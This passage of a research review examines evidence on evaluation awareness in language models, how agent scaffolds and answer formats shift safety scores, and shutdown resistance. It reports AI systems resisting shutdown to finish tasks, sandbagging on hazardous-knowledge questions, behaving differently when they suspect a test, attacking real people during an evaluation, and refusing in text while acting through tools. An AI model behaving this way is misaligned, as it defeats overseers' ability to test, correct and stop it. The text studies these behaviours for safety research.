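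Probes are usually judged by their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A useless probe scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The best probe built from these simple pairs reached 0.816, compared with 0.598 for a classifier that counted special characters, 0.584 for one that used only the length of the prompt, and 0.517 for a random direction. The researchers concluded that the probe had found a real feature of evaluation awareness. In four sets of deception tests, it also labeled between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like. The researchers took this as a sign that such tests already look artificial to the model.

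### What else differs between tests and chats

A typical benchmark question has a fixed layout and perhaps four lettered options, while a typical user writes a sentence or two asking for something, so a probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones by layout alone. Nguyen and colleagues saw signs of this when some real users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark problems produced test-like readings.

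The 400 prompts have this problem in an extreme form, because the test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones are real requests from users. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a simple classifier on these labels using only the words in each prompt, with no language model involved. It reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Words such as "choice" and "say" indicated a test prompt, while "write" and "message" indicated an ordinary request.

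Unlike the probe, the classifier learned from these labels, so this doesn't mean that word counts beat the probe. But any direction that responds to layout or source will do well on these prompts. Nguyen and colleagues checked for length and special characters, which rules out only two of the many surface differences.

### Separating format from context

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a 2×2 design to separate a prompt's context (whether it comes from a test or a user) from its format.

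| | From a test | From a user |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue reasoning test | ShareGPT requests |

ShareGPT is a collection of conversations that users had with a chatbot. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote suitable requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Its instructions were to keep the task the same and not to mention a test.

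Length was a confounder because the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median request had 113. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and matched the questions in each band with an equal number of requests of similar length. This left 1,076 prompts of each kind.

Devbunova then trained two probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The standard probe learned from only two cells of the table, benchmark questions and ordinary requests, so format and context always varied together. The paired probe learned from all four cells, so format no longer predicted the right label. The table shows how often each probe labeled a prompt as evaluation.

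| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual lines | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe labeled 94.5% of the requests in benchmark format as evaluation, and none of the ordinary requests. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without adding any benchmark structure had almost no effect, so the difference came from the layout.

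In an early version of the experiment, DeepSeek sometimes added an answer when it changed a prompt's layout, so those rewrites changed both content and format. With these rewrites, the standard probe labeled only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice versions as evaluation. The figure rose to about 94% after Devbunova removed the answers, which shows that the added text had been hiding part of the effect of format.

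These results are good evidence that the standard probe responds to format. It is less clear that labeling the rewritten requests as evaluation is a mistake. Real users seldom give a chatbot four lettered options, so a person who saw only the rewritten text might also guess that it came from a test. A model could likewise infer from the format that it is being tested. The standard probe would give the same reading whether the model had made that inference or had only registered the layout.

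### Did the new probe learn to recognize tests?

Devbunova concludes that paired training restored the correct classification and that the new probe learned the underlying concept. The first claim is true of these four groups of prompts, but the evidence for the second is weak.

All the free-form test items came from MuTual, and Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue. An opening line may contain no question, so it is hard to see how a model could tell from it that it is being tested. The probe still labeled every one of these lines as evaluation. It may have learned to recognize MuTual's style, or the lines' length, since they were shorter than the other prompts and were not included in the length matching.

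The ordinary prompts have a similar problem, because both groups of them came from ShareGPT. A probe could pass the test by recognizing the subjects ShareGPT users ask about, without representing evaluation. Devbunova held back 20% of the prompts for testing, but these came from the same sources as the other 80%, so the high scores don't show that the probe works on prompts from new sources.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests that researchers use to test safety. Like the MuTual lines, these prompts come from tests but mostly don't look like exam questions. The paired probe labeled all the MuTual lines as evaluation and none of the harmful requests, as one would expect if it had learned to recognize MuTual. Another possible explanation is that the model didn't take the harmful requests for tests, since real users send them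 too. Either way, a developer could not use this probe to find out whether a model recognizes safety tests.

A stronger experiment would use several sources for every cell of the design, train the probe on all but one, and test it on the one left out. It would also include more models. Devbunova studied one model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models whose awareness worries developers. The study also used only linear probes, which can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

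### Does awareness grow with model size?

Two studies that used probes to compare models disagree about whether evaluation awareness rises predictably with size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They reported that awareness rises with size according to a power law, and suggested using the trend to forecast deceptive behavior in larger models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, with more sizes per family, and did not find a power law. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and partly recovered as model size increased.

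Both studies took their directions from a single set of prompt pairs. Noël tested how much the choice of prompts matters. Noël wrote six passages that tell the model it is in a test and six that tell it the opposite, and combined them into 36 pairs of framings. Each framing surrounded exactly the same task text, so only the framing could account for differences between the resulting directions. The score was the same kind that the earlier studies had used:

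score = largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all the model's layers

The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the 36 pairs. All three pairs use the same test framing, which describes "a supervised trial environment" where people watch for misconduct. The pairs differ only in what the ordinary framing describes.

| Ordinary framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
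|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that awareness grows with size if they chose the first framing, and that it shrinks if they chose the last. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive in 21 pairs and negative in 15.

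With only four models, strong positive and negative correlations can easily arise by chance, so the range alone is weak evidence. Noël therefore split the test items into random halves and calculated each framing's trend separately on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, so the trend depends substantially on the framing and much less on which test items Noël used.

Noël also defends the range by noting that both published correlations fall inside it, but this is a weak argument because nearly any correlation would. Results from other models are more useful. Across framings, the correlation ranged from −0.62 to above +0.99 on six sizes of Qwen3, and from −0.84 to above +0.99 on four sizes of OLMo-2. Most framings gave a positive trend in both families, including 83% of those on OLMo-2. Scores may really tend to rise with model size, but a single framing is an unreliable way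 to test this.

The framings differ in several ways at once, which may explain the conflicting trends. A supervised trial differs from a private chat partly in testing, but also in surveillance, formality and who is present. It differs from an agent's job in other ways. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), while two directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37. What all the framings share accounted for 27% of the variance in the directions.

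### Why more framings help and more test items don't

Noël analyzed the probe scores with *generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing that divides the variance in scores among its sources. For example, a student's essay mark depends on the student, the topic and the grader. Average differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in their probe scores.

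Even a perfect instrument would attribute only a small share to the model if the four models were equally aware. The interaction between model and framing is a more serious problem, because the ranking of the models changes with the framing. Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement between rankings, was only 0.066 across the 36 pairs, far below any value that Mizrahi and colleagues found for reworded instructions.

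The generalizability coefficient measures how well a design can compare models. If a researcher uses *k* framings and *n* sets of test items, then

coefficient = *M* / (*M* + *F*/*k* + *I*/*n* + *R*/(*kn*))

*M* is the variance between models, *F* and *I* are the variances from the interactions of model with framing and of model with test items, and *R* is the remainder. A coefficient of 1 means that the observed differences between models would hold with other framings and items, and a coefficient near 0 means that the differences mostly reflect the researcher's choice of framings and items. A framing that raises every model's score equally does not affect the comparison, so the formula leaves out that variance.

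Suppose, with invented numbers, that *M*, *I* and *R* are each 1 and *F* is 9. With one framing and one set of items, the coefficient is 1/12, or about 0.08. Using 100 sets of items with one framing raises it only to 0.10, because *F* is still 9. Using 100 framings with one set of items raises it to 0.48. Using ten framings with ten sets of items, which is also 100 combinations, raises it to 0.50.

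As with the boiler letter, averaging reduces only the variance from whatever the experimenter samples more of. In Noël's data, *F* was 13.4 times as large as *I*. The coefficient for a design with one framing was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

Even 0.541 is well below the usual standard of 0.80. Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough if the models really differed as much as the published scores suggest. But the published scores for these four models span 0.102, while their averages over all 36 framings span only 0.023. For OLMo-2, where the models differed more, the estimate based on the data was that ten framings would be enough.

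The exact figures are uncertain because the main analysis covers only four models from one family. The model's share of the variance was between 2.3% and 3.2% for Qwen3, depending on the prompt template, and 13.1% for OLMo-2. That share also depends on how varied the framings are, and one researcher wrote all of them. In all three families, though, the interaction between model and framing accounted for more variance than differences between models did.

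Small details of the software also affect the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit a published description but differed in details such as whether to count blank tokens. Differences between the versions accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. At one point, changing the invisible characters that end each line reversed the sign of a main result.

### A direction with no information about evaluation

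Like a flip rate, a probe score needs a baseline. Noël made one from Manek's pairs, each of which contains the same question twice, once ending in the answer that suggests a test and once in the answer that doesn't. For each pair, Noël chose at random which answer to subtract from the other, then averaged the differences as usual. The resulting direction comes from the same text and model, but the random choice removes any consistent information about evaluation.

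This control direction still did well, reaching between 70% and 116% of Manek's published scores for four Qwen2.5 models. Noël tested it with two prompt layouts because the released code contained both and did not show which one had produced the published scores. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, and the control averaged 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other. No model's published score was clearly higher than the control's score under both layouts.

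A direction without information can score this high for two reasons. The test prompts and ordinary prompts differ so much in form that many arbitrary directions separate them to some extent. The score is also the best result from 24 to 36 layers, and it counts separation regardless of which group scores higher, so chance can inflate it. Nguyen and colleagues' random direction reached an AUROC of only 0.517 partly because they applied it only at the layer they had already chosen for the real probe. Their probe's AUROC of 0.816 was also further from chance than any of the four Qwen scores, and Noël did not run the control on the 70B model they used. The Qwen results therefore don't show that Nguyen and colleagues' probe carries no information.

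The reanalysis partly supported the claim that scores rise with model size. When Noël subtracted the score that choosing the best layer would produce by chance, the correlation in the data from Chaudhary and colleagues fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. But Noël could not run the stronger control on those models, and the original study used only one set of pairs. Chaudhary and colleagues also left out the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, and cited reports that Qwen had seen benchmark data in training. In Noël's experiment, the small Qwen models outscored the large ones with half of the framings, so the choice of prompts could also explain why Qwen's scores did not rise with size.

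Manek also reported that the layer with the best score comes earlier in larger models. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer typically varied over about a quarter of the model's depth, and in one case over 83% of it. The best layer may really come earlier in larger models, but this measure is too imprecise to show it.

### Steering toward awareness

These criticisms concern the probes and don't show that models fail to recognize tests, a point Devbunova and Noël both make. A probe that mostly measures something else provides little evidence about whether a model recognizes a test, but the model may still recognize it.

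Steering, as in the experiments with emotion vectors, provides different evidence because the prompt stays the same. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built directions from pairs that told the model it was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". They added these directions to the activations of four models and had GPT-5.4 rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each output showed awareness of a test. Steering toward evaluation raised the average rating in each model, with the largest increase ranging from 0.2 to 1.5 points across models. The directions therefore affect what models say, but a direction built partly from the word "evaluator" might make a model talk about evaluators without changing what it would do in a test.

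Without steering, the probe scores had almost no relation to the models' outputs. The correlation was below 0.19 for all six models in that part of the study, and for four of them it was no higher than a random direction could produce. This is only weak evidence against the probe, because there was little variation for any probe to predict. All the prompts came from one honesty test, and at least 93.9% of each model's outputs were rated 0.

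Nguyen and colleagues tested whether steering with their probes changes a model's behavior. They prompted Llama to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence that suggested real deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. A probe can therefore distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones even if steering with it has little effect on sandbagging.

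### Evidence from what models say and do

The behavioral evidence for evaluation awareness doesn't depend on probes. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which Devbunova cites, leading models judged whether transcripts came from tests or real use with an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for humans. Format may well have helped the models, but a model that recognizes a test by its format has still recognized it. Because the researchers asked for this judgment, the study shows that models can recognize tests, but not whether they do so unprompted.

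Recent models often raise the possibility that they are being tested, without being prompted to. In December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The same story reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

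The 96% is strong evidence that the model often considers whether it is being tested. It doesn't measure how well the model tells tests from real use, because that also requires the rate in real use. If the model raised the possibility in 96% of ordinary tasks too, it would have no ability to tell them apart. The model can also consider the possibility without believing it.

Models can be wrong about what is part of a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real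 people. A model's statement that it is in a simulation therefore doesn't reliably explain why it acted as it did.

Whether awareness of a test changes behavior is a separate question from how common it is. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), that removing awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced that behavior. If the intervention changed nothing else, a test can make a model look safer than it is. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a more elaborate analysis of the model's internal state and found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company published little about the size or direction of the effect on behavior.

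An experimenter could estimate that effect by running the same task with and without many different cues that suggest a test. A change in how often the model mentions tests would confirm that the cues worked. Harmless rewordings would provide the baseline. The answer format would have to stay the same, because it can change a safety score even if the model never thinks about being tested.

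## Do agent scaffolds make models less safe?

The software around a model, called a scaffold, can also change the answer format, sometimes without the tester noticing. A scaffold splits tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls. AI agents depend on scaffolds, but most safety benchmarks send each question straight to the model, so a good score may not carry over to an agent built on the same model.

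Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether agent scaffolds make models less safe. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose an analysis to suit the results.

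- *ReAct* has the model reason, call a simple tool such as a calculator, and read the result, for up to five rounds.
- The *multi-agent* scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the answer for bias, flattery and errors, after which the first copy may revise it once.
- *Map-reduce* has the model split the question into sub-questions, answer each one in a separate call, and combine the results.

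The table shows the share of safe answers in direct use and the change in percentage points with each scaffold. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. (Gemini 3 Pro has no sycophancy results.)

| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | The answer the passage supports, or "unknown" if it supports none | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
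| TruthfulQA | The true answer, not a common misconception | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Helping with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | Not choosing the opinion that would please the user | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All | | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points overall (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). The other two scaffolds stayed within 2 points of direct use, the margin Gringras had set in advance for calling two results equivalent. Opus 4.6 also helped build the test software, but map-reduce still lowered measured safety by 5.6 points when the analysis excluded that model.

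The largest loss is on TruthfulQA, where an "unsafe" answer may be a harmless misconception, so the loss doesn't clearly show that splitting up a task makes a model less safe. The gain on XSTest and OR-Bench is not clearly an improvement either. Of those 500 requests, 375 are harmless, so a model that never refused anything would score 75%, about the same as the six models' average in direct use. With map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests (37% instead of 57%), but Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful ones (83% instead of 94%).

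### The missing answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. In the map-reduce scaffold, the calls that answer the sub-questions, known as workers, receive only their own sub-question. Gringras recorded the prompts in 150 map-reduce runs. Lettered options appeared in 75 of the prompts that entered the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts. The workers therefore answered in free text, and a final call, which received the original question and its options, had to turn their answers into a letter. If no option matched the workers' answers, the final call might well pick a wrong one.

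Switching to map-reduce therefore changed both the number of calls and the format of the question. To separate the two effects, Gringras added the answer options to every worker prompt, with a note to take them into account. Five models answered 100 questions from BBQ and 100 from TruthfulQA.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
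| Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0% | 50.5% | 70.5% | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5% | 67.0% | 78.0% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% | 0% |

Across the five models, map-reduce produced 173 fewer safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. The recovered share is imprecise for single models. GPT-5.2's was 40%, with a confidence interval from 4% to 67%. The added note might have helped by itself, and the options give the workers information as well as a format. Still, most of the loss on these two benchmarks seems to come from what the scaffold left out of the prompts.

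Longer reasoning does not explain the loss. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length in a single call with the answer options in the prompt, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered the same models' scores by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions. A small test with DeepSeek suggests that map-reduce need not lower accuracy much. On 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's version lowered accuracy by 28 points, but a version built with LangChain, in which workers also see the original question, lowered it by only 4.

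### What the critic was told to look for

The multi-agent scaffold's overall change of −0.8 points combines a clear loss on BBQ with a clear gain on TruthfulQA. The workers' missing options can't explain the BBQ loss, because this scaffold doesn't split the question. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions that the passage answers, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is correct. One would expect this pattern if a critic that looks for bias pushes the model toward "unknown" even when the passage names the right person.

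Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only the review instructions. With minimal instructions, BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 points of direct use for all six models. With instructions to search aggressively for bias, it fell for all six, by 2 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA. The wording of the review instructions therefore mattered more than the extra calls, although Gringras did not run the planned significance tests on these results.

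### Multiple-choice and open-ended scores

The lost options led Gringras to test how much format matters without any splitting. Five models answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The comparison was not in the original registered plan, but Gringras fixed its design before collecting the data. It included two knowledge tests as controls.

| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
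|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The gaps run from about 5 to 20 points, excluding the ten questions about AI, which are too few to reveal much. The open-ended form raised the safety scores and lowered the score on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. It also changed which model resisted sycophancy most often, from GPT-5.2 in multiple choice (57%, against 42% for Opus) to Opus in the open-ended form (75%, against 60% for GPT-5.2).

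This comparison is confounded because the two formats were scored differently. A program extracted the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the open-ended ones. A judge may accept an evasive reply that argues both sides, whereas the model must pick one answer to a multiple-choice question. The 19.6-point difference could reflect a change in the model's behavior, more lenient scoring, or both. Gringras acknowledges this and treats the gaps as differences between whole testing procedures.

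The available checks don't settle whether the judge scored open-ended answers too leniently. An AI model reviewed 30 of the open-ended BBQ answers and found no lenient marks, but no person rescored the answers without knowing the original marks. The lower open-ended score on MMLU shows that the judge did not inflate every score, but the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark and could have been lenient on some. A better test would have the judge score the lettered answers too, and have people score a sample of both formats.

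The format gaps can't directly explain the map-reduce result either. Open-ended answers scored higher on BBQ and TruthfulQA, yet map-reduce, whose workers answer in free text, scored lower. This may be because the judge in the format comparison scored the free-text answer itself, while map-reduce had to convert free text back into a letter. The evidence that missing options caused much of the loss therefore comes from the experiment that restored those options.

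### Findings that depend on the scoring method

XSTest and OR-Bench show the effect of scoring more directly, because Gringras scored the same 11,622 answers in two ways. An early version of the study used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases, and the final version used Gemini as a judge. Agreement between the two methods was only 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

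Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. Intermediate calls leaked information in 39.3% of cases according to keyword scoring, but in 4.4% according to the judge. The two methods also gave opposite results for DeepSeek on borderline requests, one a drop of 14.2 points and the other a rise of 3.6. Only the finding that map-reduce reduces unnecessary refusals was about the same under both methods (−15.3 and −13.7 points).

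Keyword matching fails partly because many replies are neither a plain refusal nor plain help. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) lists soft refusals, partial assistance, and help with a safety warning as examples. Scaffolds can make this worse by producing long replies that a simple program misreads. But the judge is also imperfect. Opus agreed with it on about 95% of a large sample, while GPT-5.2's agreement was 0.49 on the same 0-to-1 scale in a check of 50 answers.

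A test that reads only an agent's text can miss what the agent does, even if it judges the text perfectly. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found 219 cases, across six models, in which the model refused a harmful request in its text while carrying out the forbidden action through a tool call, even though the developer instructions stressed safety. A text-only test would have counted these cases as refusals.

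Simple software errors can also produce false findings. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, one of Gringras's scoring programs read the "I" in replies such as "I can determine that..." as the letter of an option. This produced a 48-point gap between two frameworks, which shrank to 15 points after Gringras fixed the program. Another error left the answer options out of the BBQ questions, so no model chose "unknown" and every framework seemed to make the models more biased. Gringras found both errors by reading the prompts and replies.

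### Opposite effects on the same questions

Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but it had large effects on individual models. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user on the same set of questions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
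| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

A developer who relied on the average would expect no change, but scores changed by 17 points for Opus and 19 for Llama. Llama's gain may not reflect better judgment, because Llama agreed with the user 89% of the time in direct use, and a scaffold could raise its score just by making its answers more random.

Gringras also looked at whether the sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus included such details for 50% of the questions and Llama for 26%. Opus resisted agreeing with the user 18.7% of the time when it included them and 46.0% of the time when it left them out. This could explain part of the difference between the models, but the questions where Opus included these details may differ from the others in other ways. For example, a question about politics is more likely to lead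 to a sub-question that mentions the user's politics, and may also invite more agreement.

Gringras reports that the choice of scaffold accounts for only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark accounts for 15.1%. Scaffolds may still be harmful, because opposite effects cancel out when they are averaged into a main effect. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score, for example, varied by 47.5 points across the four setups. The 15.1% is mostly due to some benchmarks being harder than others.

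### Test settings that reorder models

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested how much the test settings affect which of two models looks safer. Earlier studies had similarly tested how layout and wording affect results on tests of ability. The study ran three small open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) on five benchmarks and varied the prompt template, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples and the scoring method, for a total of 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings.

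On XSTest, these choices alone produced all six possible rankings of the three models. Without the most random setting, five of the six remained. On TruthfulQA, in the least stable pair of models, one model ranked higher in 23 of the 48 settings and the other ranked higher in most of the rest.

The table breaks down the variance in scores on the four benchmarks that allow free-text answers. "Settings" combines the main effects of the template, the randomness and the number of examples.

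| Benchmark | Model | Settings | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 9.1% | 34.7% | 44.8% |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 1.8% | 26.6% | 48.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 25.4% | 18.7% | 41.0% |
| XSTest | 9.3% | 22.2% | 53.9% |

The settings mattered more than the model on every benchmark except TruthfulQA. But only interactions between model and settings can reorder the models. The interaction column also includes interactions among the settings, so the changes in order are more direct evidence than the variance shares that the ranking depends on the settings. The model's share is also small partly because the three models chosen were similar in size and ability.

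Some of the reversals are probably due to chance. With about 295 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of roughly 2 points, and Li and colleagues counted any difference between two models, however small. But chance can't explain the largest effects. Qwen's TruthfulQA score moved by up to 47 points when only the scoring method changed, from reading the written answer to comparing the probabilities of the options.

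Larger models were more stable on some benchmarks but not all. In a test with just four settings, the gap between the highest and lowest XSTest scores shrank from 35 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 7 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew from 49 points to 63.

### Relying on one safety score

If a regulator set a pass mark of 50% on TruthfulQA, Mistral-7B would pass under 24 of the 48 settings and fail under the other 24. The regulator would have to fix the settings in advance, because otherwise a company could choose ones under which its model passes. Publishing the settings may not be enough to make a score reproducible. Li and colleagues ran Qwen on TruthfulQA with three popular testing packages under the same nominal settings and got 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7%. The packages present and score the answer options differently, and they may also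 have drawn different questions.

A safety score's margin of error should also account for how requests are worded. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests in five forms, including versions translated into another language and back. Six of 20 comparisons between forms showed significant differences after correction, and most of those changes made the models safer. No single form was the most dangerous for every model, so testing only one supposed worst case would not be enough.

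Combining several benchmarks into one number doesn't solve the problem. Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient, which Noël used for evaluation-awareness probes, to see whether differences between models would hold with other scaffolds and benchmarks. The estimate was 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, so the composite score could be anything from useless to quite reliable for comparing models.

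The safest course for a developer is to test the model inside the scaffold she plans to release, using the answer format her users will see, and to report each benchmark separately. She should also record the prompt sent in each call. In Gringras's study, reading the worker prompts would have revealed the missing options before anyone concluded that the models had become less safe.

### Severe risks

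Gringras calls bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and unnecessary refusals "proxy" safety properties, and did not test whether models would help with weapons, hacking or deception. The 7.3-point loss can't be used to estimate how a scaffold affects those risks, especially since the direction of the effect varied even among the four proxies.

Question format affects how often models refuse in at least one kind of severe-risk test. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed the options and put each question to Llama-3.1-8B ten times and to Qwen3-8B eight times. The models refused a substantial share of these open-ended questions, though Qwen refused much less often than Llama. They almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, and they chose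 the right option about as often on questions they usually refused in open-ended form as on the others.

The scoring differed here too. In multiple choice, only the most probable first token counted, while in the open-ended form a program searched up to 256 tokens of the response for refusal phrases. Evidence from inside Llama suggests the format itself also matters. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled ten of the model's components that favor answer letters, the probability of a token that typically begins a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5% on questions the model usually refused in open-ended form. Disabling random components had little effect. A high WMDP score is therefore evidence that a model knows hazardous facts, but little evidence of whether it would share them with someone who asked.

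Other studies have directly measured how often agents refuse harmful requests. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) kept the model and the requests fixed and found that the refusal rate fell from 58% with chatbot inputs to 3% with agent inputs. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models with and without the scaffolds of several science agents. In one case, the DrugAgent scaffold raised compliance with harmful requests by 70 points, to 72%, while the STELLA scaffold left compliance unchanged or slightly lower for all four models tested. Scaffolds can therefore severely weaken a model's refusals, but the effect of one scaffold does not reliably predict the effect of another. Compliance is also only part of the risk, because a model that agrees to a dangerous request may still give a wrong or useless answer.

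## Shutdown resistance: a drive to survive or an unclear instruction?

Another severe risk is an agent that keeps working when someone tries to switch it off. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies the risk of losing control of AI, found in tests that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a list of math problems. The models might have a drive to survive, or the prompt might have told them both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown without making clear which took priority.

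### The math task

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials that Palisade ran with thirteen models. Each model worked on a computer set up for the test and ran a command to get each math problem. Partway through the list, the model received a notice that running the command again would shut down the computer. The model could run it anyway and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

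Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. In Palisade's early experiments, Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted.

The researchers then told the models, in the user's message, to allow the shutdown. This lowered the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but Grok 4 needed a stronger instruction.

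| Instruction | Grok 4's resistance rate |
|---|---|
| None | 88–95% |
| Allow the shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | 67% |
| Allow it, with priority over "literally any other instruction" | 2% |

The instruction worked less well in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, because OpenAI trains its models to rank a developer's instructions above a user's. But the system prompt also comes before the user's message, so a model that gives more weight to later text would show the same pattern. Placing the instruction at the start of the user's message in some runs and at the end in others would show how much position matters.

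The Palisade team looked for a survival motive by adding a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again after a shutdown. Resistance rose substantially in every model they tested. They cautioned that the warning is unrealistic and that the models probably thought the situation was fictional. A useful comparison would be a warning that the computer held the only copy of someone's photographs. If resistance rose just as much, the models might be protecting anything irreplaceable, rather than themselves in particular.

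### Google DeepMind's reply

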